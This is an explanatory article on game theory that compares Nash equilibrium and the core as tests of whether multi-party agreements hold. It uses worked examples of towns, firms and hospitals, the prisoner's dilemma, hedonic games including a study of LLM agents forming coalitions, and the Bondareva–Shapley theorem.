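# Nash equilibrium and the core as tests of whether a multi-party agreement will hold

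## What does it mean for an agreement to be stable?

An agreement among several parties is stable when they keep it because none can do better by abandoning it. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, has two standard tests of stability. Nash equilibrium checks whether any party would gain by leaving alone, while the core checks whether any group would gain by leaving together. With three or more parties, the two tests can give different results, because some parties may leave together while the rest stay.

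Suppose three towns, A, B and C, have signed an agreement to build one water plant instead of three. The joint plant saves $12 million a year compared with separate plants, and the agreement gives each town $4 million of that. A town that leaves by itself has to build its own plant and saves nothing, so no town has a reason to leave alone. But A and B are close together, and a plant for just the two of them would save $9 million a year, more than the $8 million they get between them under the agreement. If they leave together and split the $9 million evenly, each gets $4.5 million.

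Town A reasoned correctly about leaving by itself, but it assumed that B would stay. That assumption fails once A and B can talk to each other and leave on the same day.

### The basic vocabulary

A *party*, or player, is anyone who can sign, keep or leave the agreement. The parties here are towns, but in other agreements they may be firms, states or institutions. A *strategy* is a party's plan of action, such as "pay into the joint plant". A *payoff* is what a party gets once everyone has chosen a strategy, measured in money or any other unit the party cares about. A's payoff under the agreement is $4 million a year, which it gets only if B and C pay too.

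A *deviation* is any change of conduct away from what the parties agreed. A town that stays on the pipes and stops paying has deviated just as much as one that gives formal notice. (The example assumes that the plant cuts off a town that does not pay. Otherwise each town could gain by deviating alone, and the agreement would be in trouble long before anyone thought of leaving in pairs.)

A *coalition* is any set of parties that can act together, such as A and B. All three towns form the *grand coalition*, and by convention a single party counts as a coalition of one. A and B become a *breakaway coalition* when they leave together because each does better in their own arrangement. The *coalition value* of a set of parties S, written v(S), is the total payoff that S can secure by itself. This is $9 million for A and B together and zero for A alone. C is further away, so we assume that a plant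 shared by C and either A or B saves only $5 million.

A *side payment* is a transfer from one party to another as part of an agreement. If C pays A and B half a million dollars each, the savings become $4.5 million for A, $4.5 million for B and $3 million for C. A and B together now have exactly the $9 million they could secure without C, so they gain nothing by leaving. C is still $3 million better off than it would be alone.

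An *externality* is an effect that a coalition's actions have on the payoffs of parties outside it. If A and B build upstream of C and pollute the river, C pays more to clean its water, even though it had no part in their decision.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no single party gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A division of the total payoff is in the core if it gives every coalition at least its coalition value. A coalition that gets less can *block* the agreement, meaning it can make all its members better off by acting on its own. The towns' equal split passes the test for single departures but fails the test for groups. With C's side payments, it passes both tests.

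### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

An agreement is *binding* if something outside the parties' own interest enforces it, as a court normally does for a contract between two firms in one country. A *self-enforcing* agreement has no outside enforcer, and the parties keep it only because doing so is in their interest. If a court will hold the three towns to their contract for thirty years, or will award C damages that exceed the gains from leaving, A and B will stay however much a plant for two would save them. Those savings then matter mainly before the contract is signed, when A and B can still decline.

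In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) described cooperative games as those in which players may communicate and form coalitions "enforced by an umpire". His own theory assumes that there are no coalitions and that each participant acts independently, without communicating with the others. Taken literally, these assumptions rule out any agreement.

*The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes three ways to interpret an equilibrium. It can be advice that no player has reason to reject, or the resting point of a process in which players adjust to one another. It can also be a self-enforcing agreement, which needs no external enforcement because each player's interest is to follow it if the others do. That condition holds when a town considers leaving alone, but it fails when a town has arranged to leave with its neighbour.

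Holt and Roth argue that without an enforcement mechanism, only equilibrium agreements are sustainable. Most agreements between states are close to this case, because no court or police force can compel states as national courts can compel towns and firms. Signing a treaty may create a legal obligation, but it does not by itself change what a state gets from keeping or breaking its promise. Other states may respond to a breach by withdrawing trust, imposing trade measures or committing a breach of their own, and these responses can be enough to hold a treaty together. Because they work through the parties' payoffs, they are part of what makes an agreement self-enforcing, not a substitute for a court. The argument applies to games without enforcement in general, and it allows for degrees. If states give a tribunal control over money or market access that they value, they have created some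 enforcement.

Holt and Roth describe a domestic case with the same structure. American appellate judges competed for law clerks by hiring earlier and earlier, until they were making offers to students two years ahead based on first-year grades. Many attempts at reform followed, the latest a year-long hiring moratorium that ended in September 2003. Holt and Roth doubted that it would be enough, because a moratorium alone left each judge with the same reason to move first. If an agreement fails the test, someone has a standing reason to leave it, but it will not necessarily collapse. Holt and Roth note that players in experiments often manage some cooperation where equilibrium theory predicts none.

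### Where the two tests come from

The idea that some parties to a bargain may drop the others is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) described economic competition as peace between the contractors while a contract lasts and war when some of them "recontract" without the consent of others. An auctioneer does this when he drops one bidder for a higher one. Edgeworth called a contract a settlement if there is no change that all its parties would accept. It is a final settlement if, in addition, nobody willing and able to recontract can upset it.

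For two parties, Edgeworth drew the settlements as a line, the *contract curve*. His example was Robinson Crusoe, who pays wages, and Friday, who supplies labour. At any point on the curve, a change that helps one of them hurts the other. Edgeworth worried about the deadlock this creates, because nothing in the bargain itself determines which point they settle on. He then extended the analysis to three or more parties.

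Historians often call the contract curve the ancestor of the core. For two parties this is right, but only for the part of the curve where each does at least as well as with no contract. For three parties, the final settlement is a closer match to the core, because two of them may still be able to leave an arrangement that the three would never unanimously agree to change.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave coalitions their first full mathematical treatment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The book's table of contents, reproduced by the Mathematical Association of America, lists, in order, a three-person majority game, the "understandings" it makes necessary, "compensations" between players, and the characteristic function, which assigns each coalition its value.

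Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) leaves coalitions out. It says that one set of strategies, with one strategy for each player, "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set is the best available reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a set that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium point, provided that players may randomise among their strategies. According to the 2004 article, Nash later recalled that von Neumann was polite about this but not enthusiastic.

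The core got its name and definition soon after. *An Outline of the History of Game Theory* traces the core to a research memorandum that Lloyd Shapley wrote at the RAND Corporation in 1952 and to Donald Gillies's 1953 Princeton thesis. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Gillies with the first explicit definition and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the idea. Gillies assumed that players can make side payments in a unit they all value equally, but Aumann dropped this assumption. Without side payments, a single total can't describe what a coalition S can achieve, so he let v(S) stand for the set of payoff combinations the coalition can reach.

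He also showed how closely the two tests are related. In his scheme, one outcome *dominates* another if every member of some coalition gets more from it and the coalition's preference is "not idle", meaning that the coalition can achieve its part of the outcome. The core consists of the outcomes that no other outcome dominates. If only one player can move at a time, while everyone else's strategy stays the same, the same method gives Nash equilibrium.

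### Four questions behind every test

Both tests use the same recipe but fill it in differently. The main questions are who may leave, what the others then do, whether those who leave can make binding agreements with one another, and whether payoffs can be transferred between parties.

The core allows any coalition to leave an agreement, whereas Nash equilibrium allows only one party to leave at a time. The number of coalitions to check grows quickly with the number of parties. Three parties form seven coalitions, counting single parties and the grand coalition, and ten parties form 1,023. Many of these could never organise themselves in practice, so it is reasonable to test only those that could. For example, in the clearinghouses that assign medical graduates to hospitals, Holt and Roth call an assignment stable if no employer and applicant would both prefer each other to the partners they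 have. The only groups to check are therefore pairs of one employer and one applicant.

Both tests make an assumption about how the remaining parties react, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to state it. Nash equilibrium takes the other parties' strategies as given, while the core builds the assumption into each coalition's value. A and B can count on their $9 million only if nothing C does afterwards can change it. If C, left alone, would draw so much water from the shared river that A and B needed a larger plant, their value would depend on what they expected C to do. Aumann already had two ways of calculating that value, which do not always agree.

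Parties that leave an agreement together may not be able to trust each other. Say that A and B have left, and each expects $4.5 million. C, which now saves nothing, can offer B a joint plant worth $5 million and let B keep $4.7 million of it. B and C both gain, and A ends up alone. If A foresees this, it may never leave unless B can commit itself by an enforceable contract. The core is defined as if every coalition could carry out its plan. This assumption is awkward for agreements between states, because if the parties cannot bind themselves in the original treaty, it is hard to see why a few of them could do so in a breakaway one. Later theories drop the assumption, though they differ over which departures from a breakaway coalition to count.

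Side payments let C keep its neighbours in, but they can also hold a breakaway together. Suppose the plant for two would save A $6 million and B $3 million. With transfers, A can pay B enough to make leaving worthwhile for both. If the law forbids towns to pay one another, B would drop from $4 million to $3 million by leaving, so it stays, and the breakaway fails even though its total saving is still $9 million. But if the smaller plant would save A and B $4.5 million each without any transfer, the same law would stop C from matching that.

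Players cannot transfer some payoffs, such as security or prestige, to one another, or can do so only at a loss. Nash thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that payoffs can be transferred in general. He suggested that the description of the game can include any transfers that are really possible as moves the players may make.

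## How do a Nash equilibrium and the core judge the same agreement?

Nash equilibrium and the core require different descriptions of a situation. To find a Nash equilibrium, you need to know what each party can do and what everyone gets from every combination of actions. To find the core, you need only the coalition values, one total for each set of parties. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, calls a coalition described this way a "black box" because you know which payoffs its members can reach but not what they would do to reach them. To compare the two tests on one agreement, you therefore have to describe it both ways. A simple method is to treat signing as a move in a game.

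### Three definitions

Let N be the set of parties, numbered 1 to n. A *strategy profile* a lists one strategy for each party, and uᵢ(a) is party i's payoff when everyone follows a.

A profile a is a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every party i and every profile b that differs from a only in i's own strategy,

uᵢ(b) ≤ uᵢ(a).

A profile a is a *strong Nash equilibrium* if there is no coalition S and no profile b, differing from a only in the strategies of members of S, such that

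uᵢ(b) > uᵢ(a) for every i in S.

Parties outside S act the same way in b as in a. Because a single party counts as a coalition, every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The grand coalition of all parties counts too, so no change from a strong Nash equilibrium would benefit everyone.

*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) traces the definition to Aumann's work of 1959. Some authors use a stricter version. In *A One-Stage Model of Link Formation and Payoff Division*, Slikker and van den Nouweland (1997) let a coalition upset a profile if one member gains and no other loses. If the members can pay one another, the two versions are equivalent, because a member that gains can share a little of its gain with the rest.

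For the core, let x be a division that gives xᵢ to party i, and write x(S) for the total that x gives to the members of S. The *core* is the set of all divisions x that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equation makes the division *efficient*, meaning that the parties hand out exactly what they can earn together. The definition also has one inequality for each coalition. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) gives the same definition, with values that can represent either benefits or cost savings, and notes that in some games no division meets all the conditions, so the core is empty.

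For a single party, the inequality is xᵢ ≥ v({i}), meaning the party gets at least its solo value. An efficient division that meets this condition for every party is an *imputation*. Vincent Knight's textbook chapter *The Core* describes the solo condition as the weakest possible stability requirement.

### Three firms with 100 to divide

Suppose three firms can earn 100 together. Any two of them can earn 60 without the third, and a firm alone earns 0. They agree that firm 1 gets 50, firm 2 gets 30 and firm 3 gets 20. There are seven coalitions to check.

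| Coalition | Gets under the agreement | Can earn by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Firm 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Firm 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 80 | 60 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 70 | 60 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 50 | 60 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

No firm gains by leaving alone. But firms 2 and 3 get 50 between them under the agreement and could earn 60 by leaving together. If they split the 60 as 35 and 25, each is 5 better off, and firm 1 falls from 50 to nothing.

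Firm 1 can prevent this by taking less. Firms 2 and 3 need at least 60 between them to stay, which leaves at most 40 for firm 1. The same reasoning holds for the other two firms, so in the core no firm gets more than 40. That limit is what each firm adds to the other two, since they earn 60 without it and 100 with it. In the core of any game, xᵢ is at most v(N) minus the value of the coalition of everyone except i.

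Since each firm can get at most 40, any two firms get at most 80 together, which leaves at least 20 for the third. The core therefore consists of the divisions of 100 in which every firm gets between 20 and 40. Every such division is in the core because, when no firm gets more than 40, every pair gets at least 60.

The minimum is 20, even though a firm alone earns nothing, because each firm is a possible partner for either of the others. If firm 3 got only 10, the other two would share 90, so at least one of them would have more than 40. Firm 3 could then leave with the other one, and both would gain.

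The solo test rules out very little here. Any division of the 100 passes if it gives nobody a negative amount, even if firm 1 gets everything. These divisions form a triangle when plotted, and the core covers one twenty-fifth of its area.

A division in the core need not be fair, and Serrano warns against reading the core as a theory of fairness. *The Core* gives an example in which three adventurers, Ren, Azel and Quinn, have 1,000 gold coins to divide. Ren and Azel could get 900 without Quinn, Azel and Quinn could get 600 without Ren, Ren and Quinn could get 400 without Azel, and nobody gets anything alone. The Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds to the groups it might join, gives Ren 350, Azel 450 and Quinn 200. This split passes the solo test because everyone gets more than they would alone, but it is outside the core because Ren and Azel get 800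 together when they could have 900. Quinn adds only 100 to what the other two can get, so no core division gives Quinn more than 100. One core division gives Ren 400, Azel 600 and Quinn nothing.

### Signing as a move in a game

Nash equilibrium can't yet be applied to the three firms, because coalition values don't include any strategies. A *signing game* adds them. Without seeing the others' submissions, each party names one coalition it belongs to and proposes a division of that coalition's value among the members. A coalition forms only if all its members name it and propose the same division, in which case they get the amounts they proposed. A party whose coalition does not form gets its solo value.

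Borm and Tijs (1992) introduced a closely related game in *Strategic claim games corresponding to an NTU-game*. According to Slikker and van den Nouweland, each player in that game names a coalition and the amount it wants for joining.

Now take any efficient division x, and suppose that every party signs it by naming the grand coalition and x.

Unanimous signature is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each party gets at least its solo value. If party i submits a different paper, the grand coalition with division x lacks a signature and does not form. No smaller coalition that includes i and somebody else can form either, because everyone else still names the grand coalition. Party i therefore ends up alone with v({i}), and gains only if v({i}) is larger than xᵢ.

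Unanimous signature is a strong Nash equilibrium exactly when x is in the core. The proof has two halves.

Suppose x is not in the core. Then some coalition S gets less than its value, so x(S) < v(S). Its members can all name S and write down a division that gives each member their share under x plus an equal part of the shortfall, v(S) − x(S). S needs no signature from anyone outside it, so it forms, and every member gains. Therefore, everyone signing x is not a strong Nash equilibrium.

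Now suppose that x is in the core, and that the members of some coalition S change their papers and all gain. Pick any member of S, and let T be the coalition that member ends up in, which may have no other members. T cannot contain anyone outside S, because outsiders still name the grand coalition and x, and if that agreement formed, nobody's payoff would have changed. Every member of T therefore belongs to S and gains, so together they get more than x(T). But they have only v(T) to share, so v(T) > x(T), which is impossible if x is in the core.

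Under the 50/30/20 agreement, if firm 2 alone writes "firms 2 and 3, 35 and 25", it gets nothing, because firm 3 has still named all three firms. If firm 3 writes the same words, both gain. Under 40/35/25, the three pairs get 75, 65 and 60, and no pair can improve on its total.

In the signing game, the core is the stronger test because every efficient division that passes it also passes the Nash test, while many divisions pass only the Nash test. It also takes more work, because the number of possible coalitions grows quickly with the number of parties. Six parties can form 63 coalitions, so a mediator who privately asks each of six delegations whether it would do better outside the agreement has made 6 of the 63 checks.

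Each of these checks is a simple sum once the coalition values are known. In a game described by strategies, the check also requires searching through all the joint actions a coalition could take. Liu and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Conitzer and Sandholm that deciding whether a symmetric two-player game has a strong Nash equilibrium is NP-complete. This means that no known method stays fast for all such games as the number of strategies grows.

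### How the rules of signing affect the result

The signing game has other Nash equilibria. In one, each firm names only itself and all three get nothing. No firm can improve on this alone because a coalition needs more than one signature. In another, firms 1 and 2 sign a 30/30 deal while firm 3 stays out. Neither is a strong Nash equilibrium, because all three firms would gain by signing 40/40/20 together.

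Serrano describes the same weakness in a bargaining game that Nash proposed in 1953. Two players each demand a share of a pie. They get what they ask for if the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, and nothing otherwise. Every split that uses up the whole pie is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which both demand everything and get nothing.

He also gives a reason to be careful with proofs that connect an equilibrium to a solution such as the core. For any set of divisions, one can write rules that give the players a division in the set if they all agree on it, and otherwise make something bad happen to them. Unanimous agreement on any of those divisions is then an equilibrium. Because this method works for every set, it doesn't help anyone understand a particular one.

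The Nash half of the signing result is vulnerable to this criticism, because a lone dissenter gets only its solo value whatever it proposes. The core half is less vulnerable, because whether a group gains by leaving depends on what it can earn by itself, not on a penalty written into the rules.

A solo deviation can achieve more under different rules. Slikker and van den Nouweland study a game in which each player offers links to others and claims an amount for each link. A link forms only if both players agree to it, and a connected group earns its coalition value if its members' claims total no more than that value. A player with two links can drop one and keep the other, so one player acting alone can reduce a group of three to a pair.

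This makes the Nash test stricter. For three-player games in which all three together earn more than any pair, they prove that an imputation can result from a Nash equilibrium exactly when at least two of the three pairs get their coalition value. The 50/30/20 division still passes, because only the pair of firms 2 and 3 gets less than the 60 that a pair can earn. The 10/45/45 division passes the Nash test in the signing game but fails here, because firm 1 and either of the other firms get only 55 between them. If firm 1 is the one with two links, it can drop firm 3 and claim 15 from its link with firm 2. Firm 2 still claims 45, so the claims add up to 60 and firm 1 gains 5.

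Every core division can result from a Nash equilibrium of the link game, for any number of players. Strong Nash equilibrium matches the core less reliably. Slikker and van den Nouweland find that strong Nash equilibria of their game often leave at least one player with zero, whereas every core division of the firms' 100 gives each firm at least 20.

The match does hold in several other settings. Borm and Tijs proved a version for games in which players cannot freely transfer payoffs. Peters, Borm and Otten (1992) showed that coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which ignores joint deviations that would themselves be unstable, can replace strong Nash equilibrium in that result. Finus and Rundshagen (2003), in *A Non-cooperative Foundation of Core-Stability in Positive Externality NTU-Coalition Games*, found a match in games where outsiders benefit when others form a coalition, under both of Aumann's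 ways of working out what a coalition can achieve.

A one-way connection exists even in some games without binding agreements. In *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010), each player offers money towards resources that several of them use. In a strong Nash equilibrium, the players pay for the cheapest overall solution, because if they were paying for a more expensive one, they could all switch together and cut everyone's bill by the same proportion. The paper also proves that if a strong Nash equilibrium exists, the corresponding game of coalition values has a division in the core.

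Players who make decisions individually can still reach the core. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a bargaining game by Perry and Reny in which any player can propose a coalition at any moment, along with a division of its gains. If everyone in the proposed coalition accepts, they leave and the others continue. If the game and all its smaller versions have non-empty cores, a certain class of self-enforcing outcomes coincides with the core. A group doesn't have to deviate all at once, because one player can start a breakaway with an offer that the group's other members want to accept.

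### When signing does not settle what the parties do

In the signing game, an agreement takes effect as soon as everyone has signed it. Many real agreements have a second stage, in which each party decides whether to do what it promised. The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard model of that decision. Two parties each choose to cooperate or defect, and Liu and colleagues use these payoffs:

| Own choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
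|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Each party gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either party could raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1 by defecting alone.

The core gives the opposite result. The two parties can earn 1.2 in total by cooperating. A party acting alone can be sure of only 0.2, its payoff when both defect. The core therefore contains every division of 1.2 that gives each party at least 0.2, including the 0.6 each that they get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is outside the core because it yields only 0.4 in total, so the pair blocks it.

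Liu and colleagues prove that no outcome of this game is a strong Nash equilibrium. If anyone cooperates, one party can gain by changing its choice alone, and if both defect, they can gain by switching to cooperation together. Letting them coordinate their choices through a shared random signal does not change this result.

The two tests disagree because the core treats an agreement to cooperate as binding, so the pair can secure the 1.2, while in a Nash equilibrium of the dilemma a promise alone does not bind the players.

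The two tests also differ in what happens to a party that defects alone. Under the Nash test, the other party keeps cooperating, so the defector gets 1. For the core, a lone party can count on only 0.2, as though its partner would stop cooperating as well. Mutual cooperation is in the core only because of this assumption. If each party could count on 1 by itself, they would need a total of 2, but together they have only 1.2.

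If the same two parties instead play the signing game, with a coalition value of 1.2 for the pair and 0.2 for each alone, signing for 0.6 each is a strong Nash equilibrium. The money at stake is the same, but signing now binds them to cooperate. The signing game is the better model for two firms whose contract a court will enforce. Without such a court, an agreement can be in the core and still give every signatory a reason to cheat.

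Serrano objects to dividing game theory along these lines. He argues that the theory behind the core identifies payoffs but does not specify how anyone would impose them. He adds that Nash equilibrium also relies on enforcement, because something must ensure that the players' choices lead to the stated outcome. Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining relies on an umpire, as did his 1951 description of cooperative games.

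Nash equilibrium works just as well in a game with an umpire, such as the signing game. The rules of a game of strategies show how agreements are enforced, so a reader can ask whether the umpire exists. Coalition values can also depend on enforcement, but a number such as 1.2 doesn't show that.

Repetition can sometimes enforce an agreement without an umpire. Aumann studied games that the same players repeat forever and identified the payoffs that are "acceptable" in the long run, roughly those that no coalition can lastingly improve on. He showed that these are the same as the payoffs in the core of the single game, under one of his definitions of what a coalition can achieve. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a party that defects can expect its partner to defect from then on, which holds it to 0.2 a round. The assumption behind the core then describes a real threat, if the parties care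 enough about later rounds.

In the dilemma without repetition or an umpire, neither test implies the other. But every strong Nash equilibrium gives payoffs in the core if the parties cannot make side payments and a coalition's value is what it can guarantee whatever the others do. If a coalition could guarantee all its members more against any response, it could also get them more against the others' current strategies, so the agreement would not be a strong Nash equilibrium. The converse is false, because mutual cooperation in the dilemma is in the core but is not even a Nash equilibrium.

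When every agreement leaves some coalition tempted to deviate, it may still help to know how large the temptation is. Liu and colleagues propose measuring the largest average gain per member that any coalition could make by deviating. Mutual cooperation scores 0.4 because one party can go from 0.6 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection also scores 0.4 because both can go from 0.2 to 0.6 by cooperating. The lowest possible score in this game is 0.1, which the parties reach by agreeing to toss a coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates. Each party's expected payoff is then 0.5. Before the toss, one party could raise its expected payoff to 0.6 by planning to defect regardless, or both could get 0.6 by switching to mutual cooperation. After the toss, though, the party that has to cooperate can gain 0.2 by defecting instead.

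### When parties choose only which group to join

In a *hedonic game*, the parties have no money to divide or promises to keep. Each chooses a group and cares only about who else is in it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use these games in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* to study how AI agents built on language models form teams.

A set of groups is *Nash-stable* if no party would rather move to another existing group or be alone. It is *core-stable* if no set of parties would all rather form a group of their own. Guo and colleagues note that in general neither property implies the other.

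Suppose the three towns from the water-plant example cannot renegotiate their shares. A and B each most prefer a plant shared by just the two of them, then one shared by all three, then one of their own. C prefers the plant for three. If all three share a plant, a town that leaves by itself can only end up alone, so the arrangement is Nash-stable. It is not core-stable, because A and B would both rather leave together.

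For the opposite case, suppose there are only two towns, A and B. A wants to share a plant with B, but B would rather be alone. If each has its own plant, the arrangement is core-stable, because the only new group would be A with B, and B does not want it. It is not Nash-stable, because A would like to join B, and under that definition a party can join a group without its consent.

Here the tests disagree because they treat consent differently, not because of enforcement. Guo and colleagues also define *individual stability*, under which a party can move only if nobody in the group it joins is made worse off. Under that rule, B can keep A out by objecting, so separate plants pass the test. When an agreement controls who can join, individual stability is a more realistic test of a solo move than Nash stability.

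Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 trials with older models, including GPT-4 and Claude-3. The agents reached Nash-stable groupings in 73.2% of cases with the team's own prompting method and in 41.8% with standard prompting. The team chose Nash stability as its main measure partly because, under its assumptions, a computer can check it quickly. But the check covers only agents that move one at a time, so a grouping could count as stable even if several agents would all have done better by leaving together.

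## When is there an agreement that no group gains by leaving?

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise, but some games have an empty core. In those games, whatever division the parties choose, some coalition can do better by leaving. Whether the core is empty depends only on the coalition values, and there is an exact test for it.

### Why a Nash equilibrium always exists

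Suppose a smuggler picks one of two roads and a patrol picks one to watch. If the patrol knows the smuggler will take the north road, it watches that road, and the smuggler then prefers the south. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. But if each tosses a fair coin to choose a road, neither can do better by changing, because both roads are equally good against a coin toss.

Nash used a similar argument in 1951 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. His proof takes any set of randomised strategies, one for each player, and shifts some of each player's probability towards the definite strategies that would do better than that player's current mixture. This rule turns every set of mixtures into another set, and a small change in the first makes only a small change in the second. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule must leave at least one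 set unchanged. At that point no player can do better by changing strategy alone, so it is an equilibrium.

No such argument works for the core. An equilibrium only has to satisfy each player separately, with the others' strategies fixed, whereas a core division has to satisfy every coalition at once from the same total.

### Three firms when a pair can earn 80

Suppose the three firms from the previous section can still earn 100 together and nothing alone, but a pair can now earn 80 instead of 60. The firms still earn most by staying together. They begin with an equal split and then make each other offers.

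| Step | Who signs | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All three | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | Firms 1 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | Firms 2 and 3 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | Firms 1 and 3 | 35 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 | All three | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| 5 | Firms 1 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

At each step, everyone who signs gets more than at the step before. The firm left out can always offer one of the other two a better deal. At step 4 all three reunite, because a pair earns 20 less than all three together. Firms 1 and 2 then get only 50 between them but could earn 80 as a pair, so step 5 repeats step 1 and the cycle can continue forever.

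If three firms can earn 100 together and any two of them can earn 80 on their own, at least one pair will gain by leaving, however the firms bargain over the 100. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' totals add up to 200, an average of 66.7 per pair. At least one pair must therefore get 66.7 or less, which is below the 80 it could earn by leaving.

By the same sum, the core is non-empty exactly when a pair can earn no more than 66.7. Up to that value, no group gains by leaving the equal split. At 66.7, the equal split is the only division in the core.

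Drawing lots among several divisions does not help here. The firms' expected payoffs still add up to 100, so at least one pair expects no more than 66.7 before the draw. Yet signing the equal split is a Nash equilibrium of the signing game.

The lecture *Cooperative Games: Definition and the Core* (Strass, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. Three hospitals each need X-ray capacity. A $5 million machine can serve one or two hospitals, and a $9 million machine can serve all three. Two hospitals that share a machine save $5 million in total compared with buying separately, and three save $6 million. If all three split the savings equally, each saves $2 million, but two of them could leave and save $2.5 million each. The third would then buy its own machine, and the hospitals would spend $10 million in total instead of $9 million.

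The parties may still settle when the core is empty, for example because they run out of time or find another round of talks too expensive. But something other than the coalition values then has to keep them from leaving the agreement.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The three-firm argument relied on counting every firm's share the same number of times. The general test uses the same method for any number of parties and any coalition values.

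Suppose each party has one year of working time to divide among the coalitions it belongs to. A coalition that operates for half the year needs all its members for that half and earns half its value. Let λ(S) be the fraction of the year that coalition S operates. These fractions are *balancing weights* if none is negative and, for every party i, the fractions for the coalitions containing i add up to 1, so that each party's year is fully used.

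Olga Bondareva proved in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, proved independently, that the core is non-empty exactly when

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balancing weights,

where the sum runs over all coalitions. In other words, no part-time schedule may earn more than the grand coalition earns in a full year. A game that meets this condition is *balanced*.

In the three-firm example, each pair gets a weight of one half. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. Each pair can earn 80, so the weighted total for the three pairs is 120. This is more than the 100 that all three firms can earn together, so the core is empty. If each pair could earn only 60, the weighted total would be 90, and these weights would not rule out an agreement in the core.

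The weights can be used to prove that no division is in the core without checking each one. The proof holds even if the firms cannot work part-time. To prove that the core is not empty, it is enough to find one division in it.

An ordinary split of the parties into separate groups is also a balanced schedule, with a weight of 1 on each group, as Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) note in *On the closest balanced game*. They give an example of four companies that can earn 100 together. Company 1 can earn 32 alone, and the other three can earn 88 without it. The core is empty because these earnings total 120, more than the four can earn together. With the three firms, by contrast, no ordinary split earns more than 100, and only the half-time schedule shows that the core is empty.

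If three parties earn at least as much together as they would under any split into separate groups, they have a core exactly when the values of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the value of all three. In the water-plant example, the pairs of towns can save 9, 5 and 5. The total of 19 is less than twice the 12 that all three can save together, so the towns have a core. The pairs of hospitals can save 15 in total, which is more than twice the 6 that all three can save together, so the hospitals have no core.

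Larger groups need many more checks. Only the *minimal* sets of coalitions need checking, which are those that contain no smaller set with balancing weights of its own. Three parties have five such sets, not counting the grand coalition by itself. According to Garcia-Segador and colleagues, nobody knows the number for more than seven parties.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof begins by considering the smallest total payout that gives every coalition at least its value. This total cannot be less than v(N), because the grand coalition is one of the coalitions. If it equals v(N), the parties have enough to cover it, so the payout is a division in the core. If it is more than v(N), the core is empty.

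Finding this payout is a *linear programme*, a problem of minimising or maximising a sum subject to conditions on other sums. Every linear programme has a partner problem, called its *dual*, which here is to find the balancing weights that make Σ λ(S) v(S) largest. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest payout equals this largest sum, so it equals v(N) exactly when no balanced schedule earns more than v(N).

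One half of the proof needs only addition. Suppose x is a division in the core. Each coalition gets at least its value, so

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The middle step holds because each party's weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum counts each share exactly once. Proving the other half is harder because it requires duality to show that a suitable division exists whenever all the schedules pass.

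For the firms with pairs worth 80, paying each firm 40 satisfies every pair and costs 120 in total. The half-time schedule also earns 120. A payout that satisfies every pair can't cost less than any schedule earns, so 120 is both the smallest such payout and the most a schedule can earn.

Bondareva used linear programming duality, while Shapley used convex cones, as *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) describes. *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022) traces both methods to the separating hyperplane theorem, by which a flat boundary can divide two convex sets that do not overlap.

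Vazirani (2023) argues in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* that the theorem has had no useful consequences for computation, because its linear programme has a variable for every subset of the parties. This is a minor problem for an agreement among a few firms, but in a large negotiation it is usually more practical to check whether the situation belongs to a type that always has a core.

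### Situations that guarantee a core

A game is *convex* if a party never adds less by joining a larger coalition than by joining a smaller one inside it. Equivalently, for any coalitions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T),

where S ∪ T contains everyone in either coalition and S ∩ T contains everyone in both. Suppose a water plant costs $10 million however many towns it serves. Two towns that share one save $10 million, three save $20 million, and each further town adds another $10 million. This game is convex.

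Every convex game has a nonempty core. We can find a division in it by lining up the parties in any order and giving each one what it adds to those ahead of it. If only the members of a coalition S had lined up, in the same order, their contributions would have added up to v(S). In the full line, each member joins the same parties and possibly others, so by convexity it gets at least as much. S therefore gets at least v(S) and has no reason to leave.

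Different orders give different divisions, and in a convex game these are the corners of the core. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) notes the converse, that a game is convex if the divisions from all the orders are in the core.

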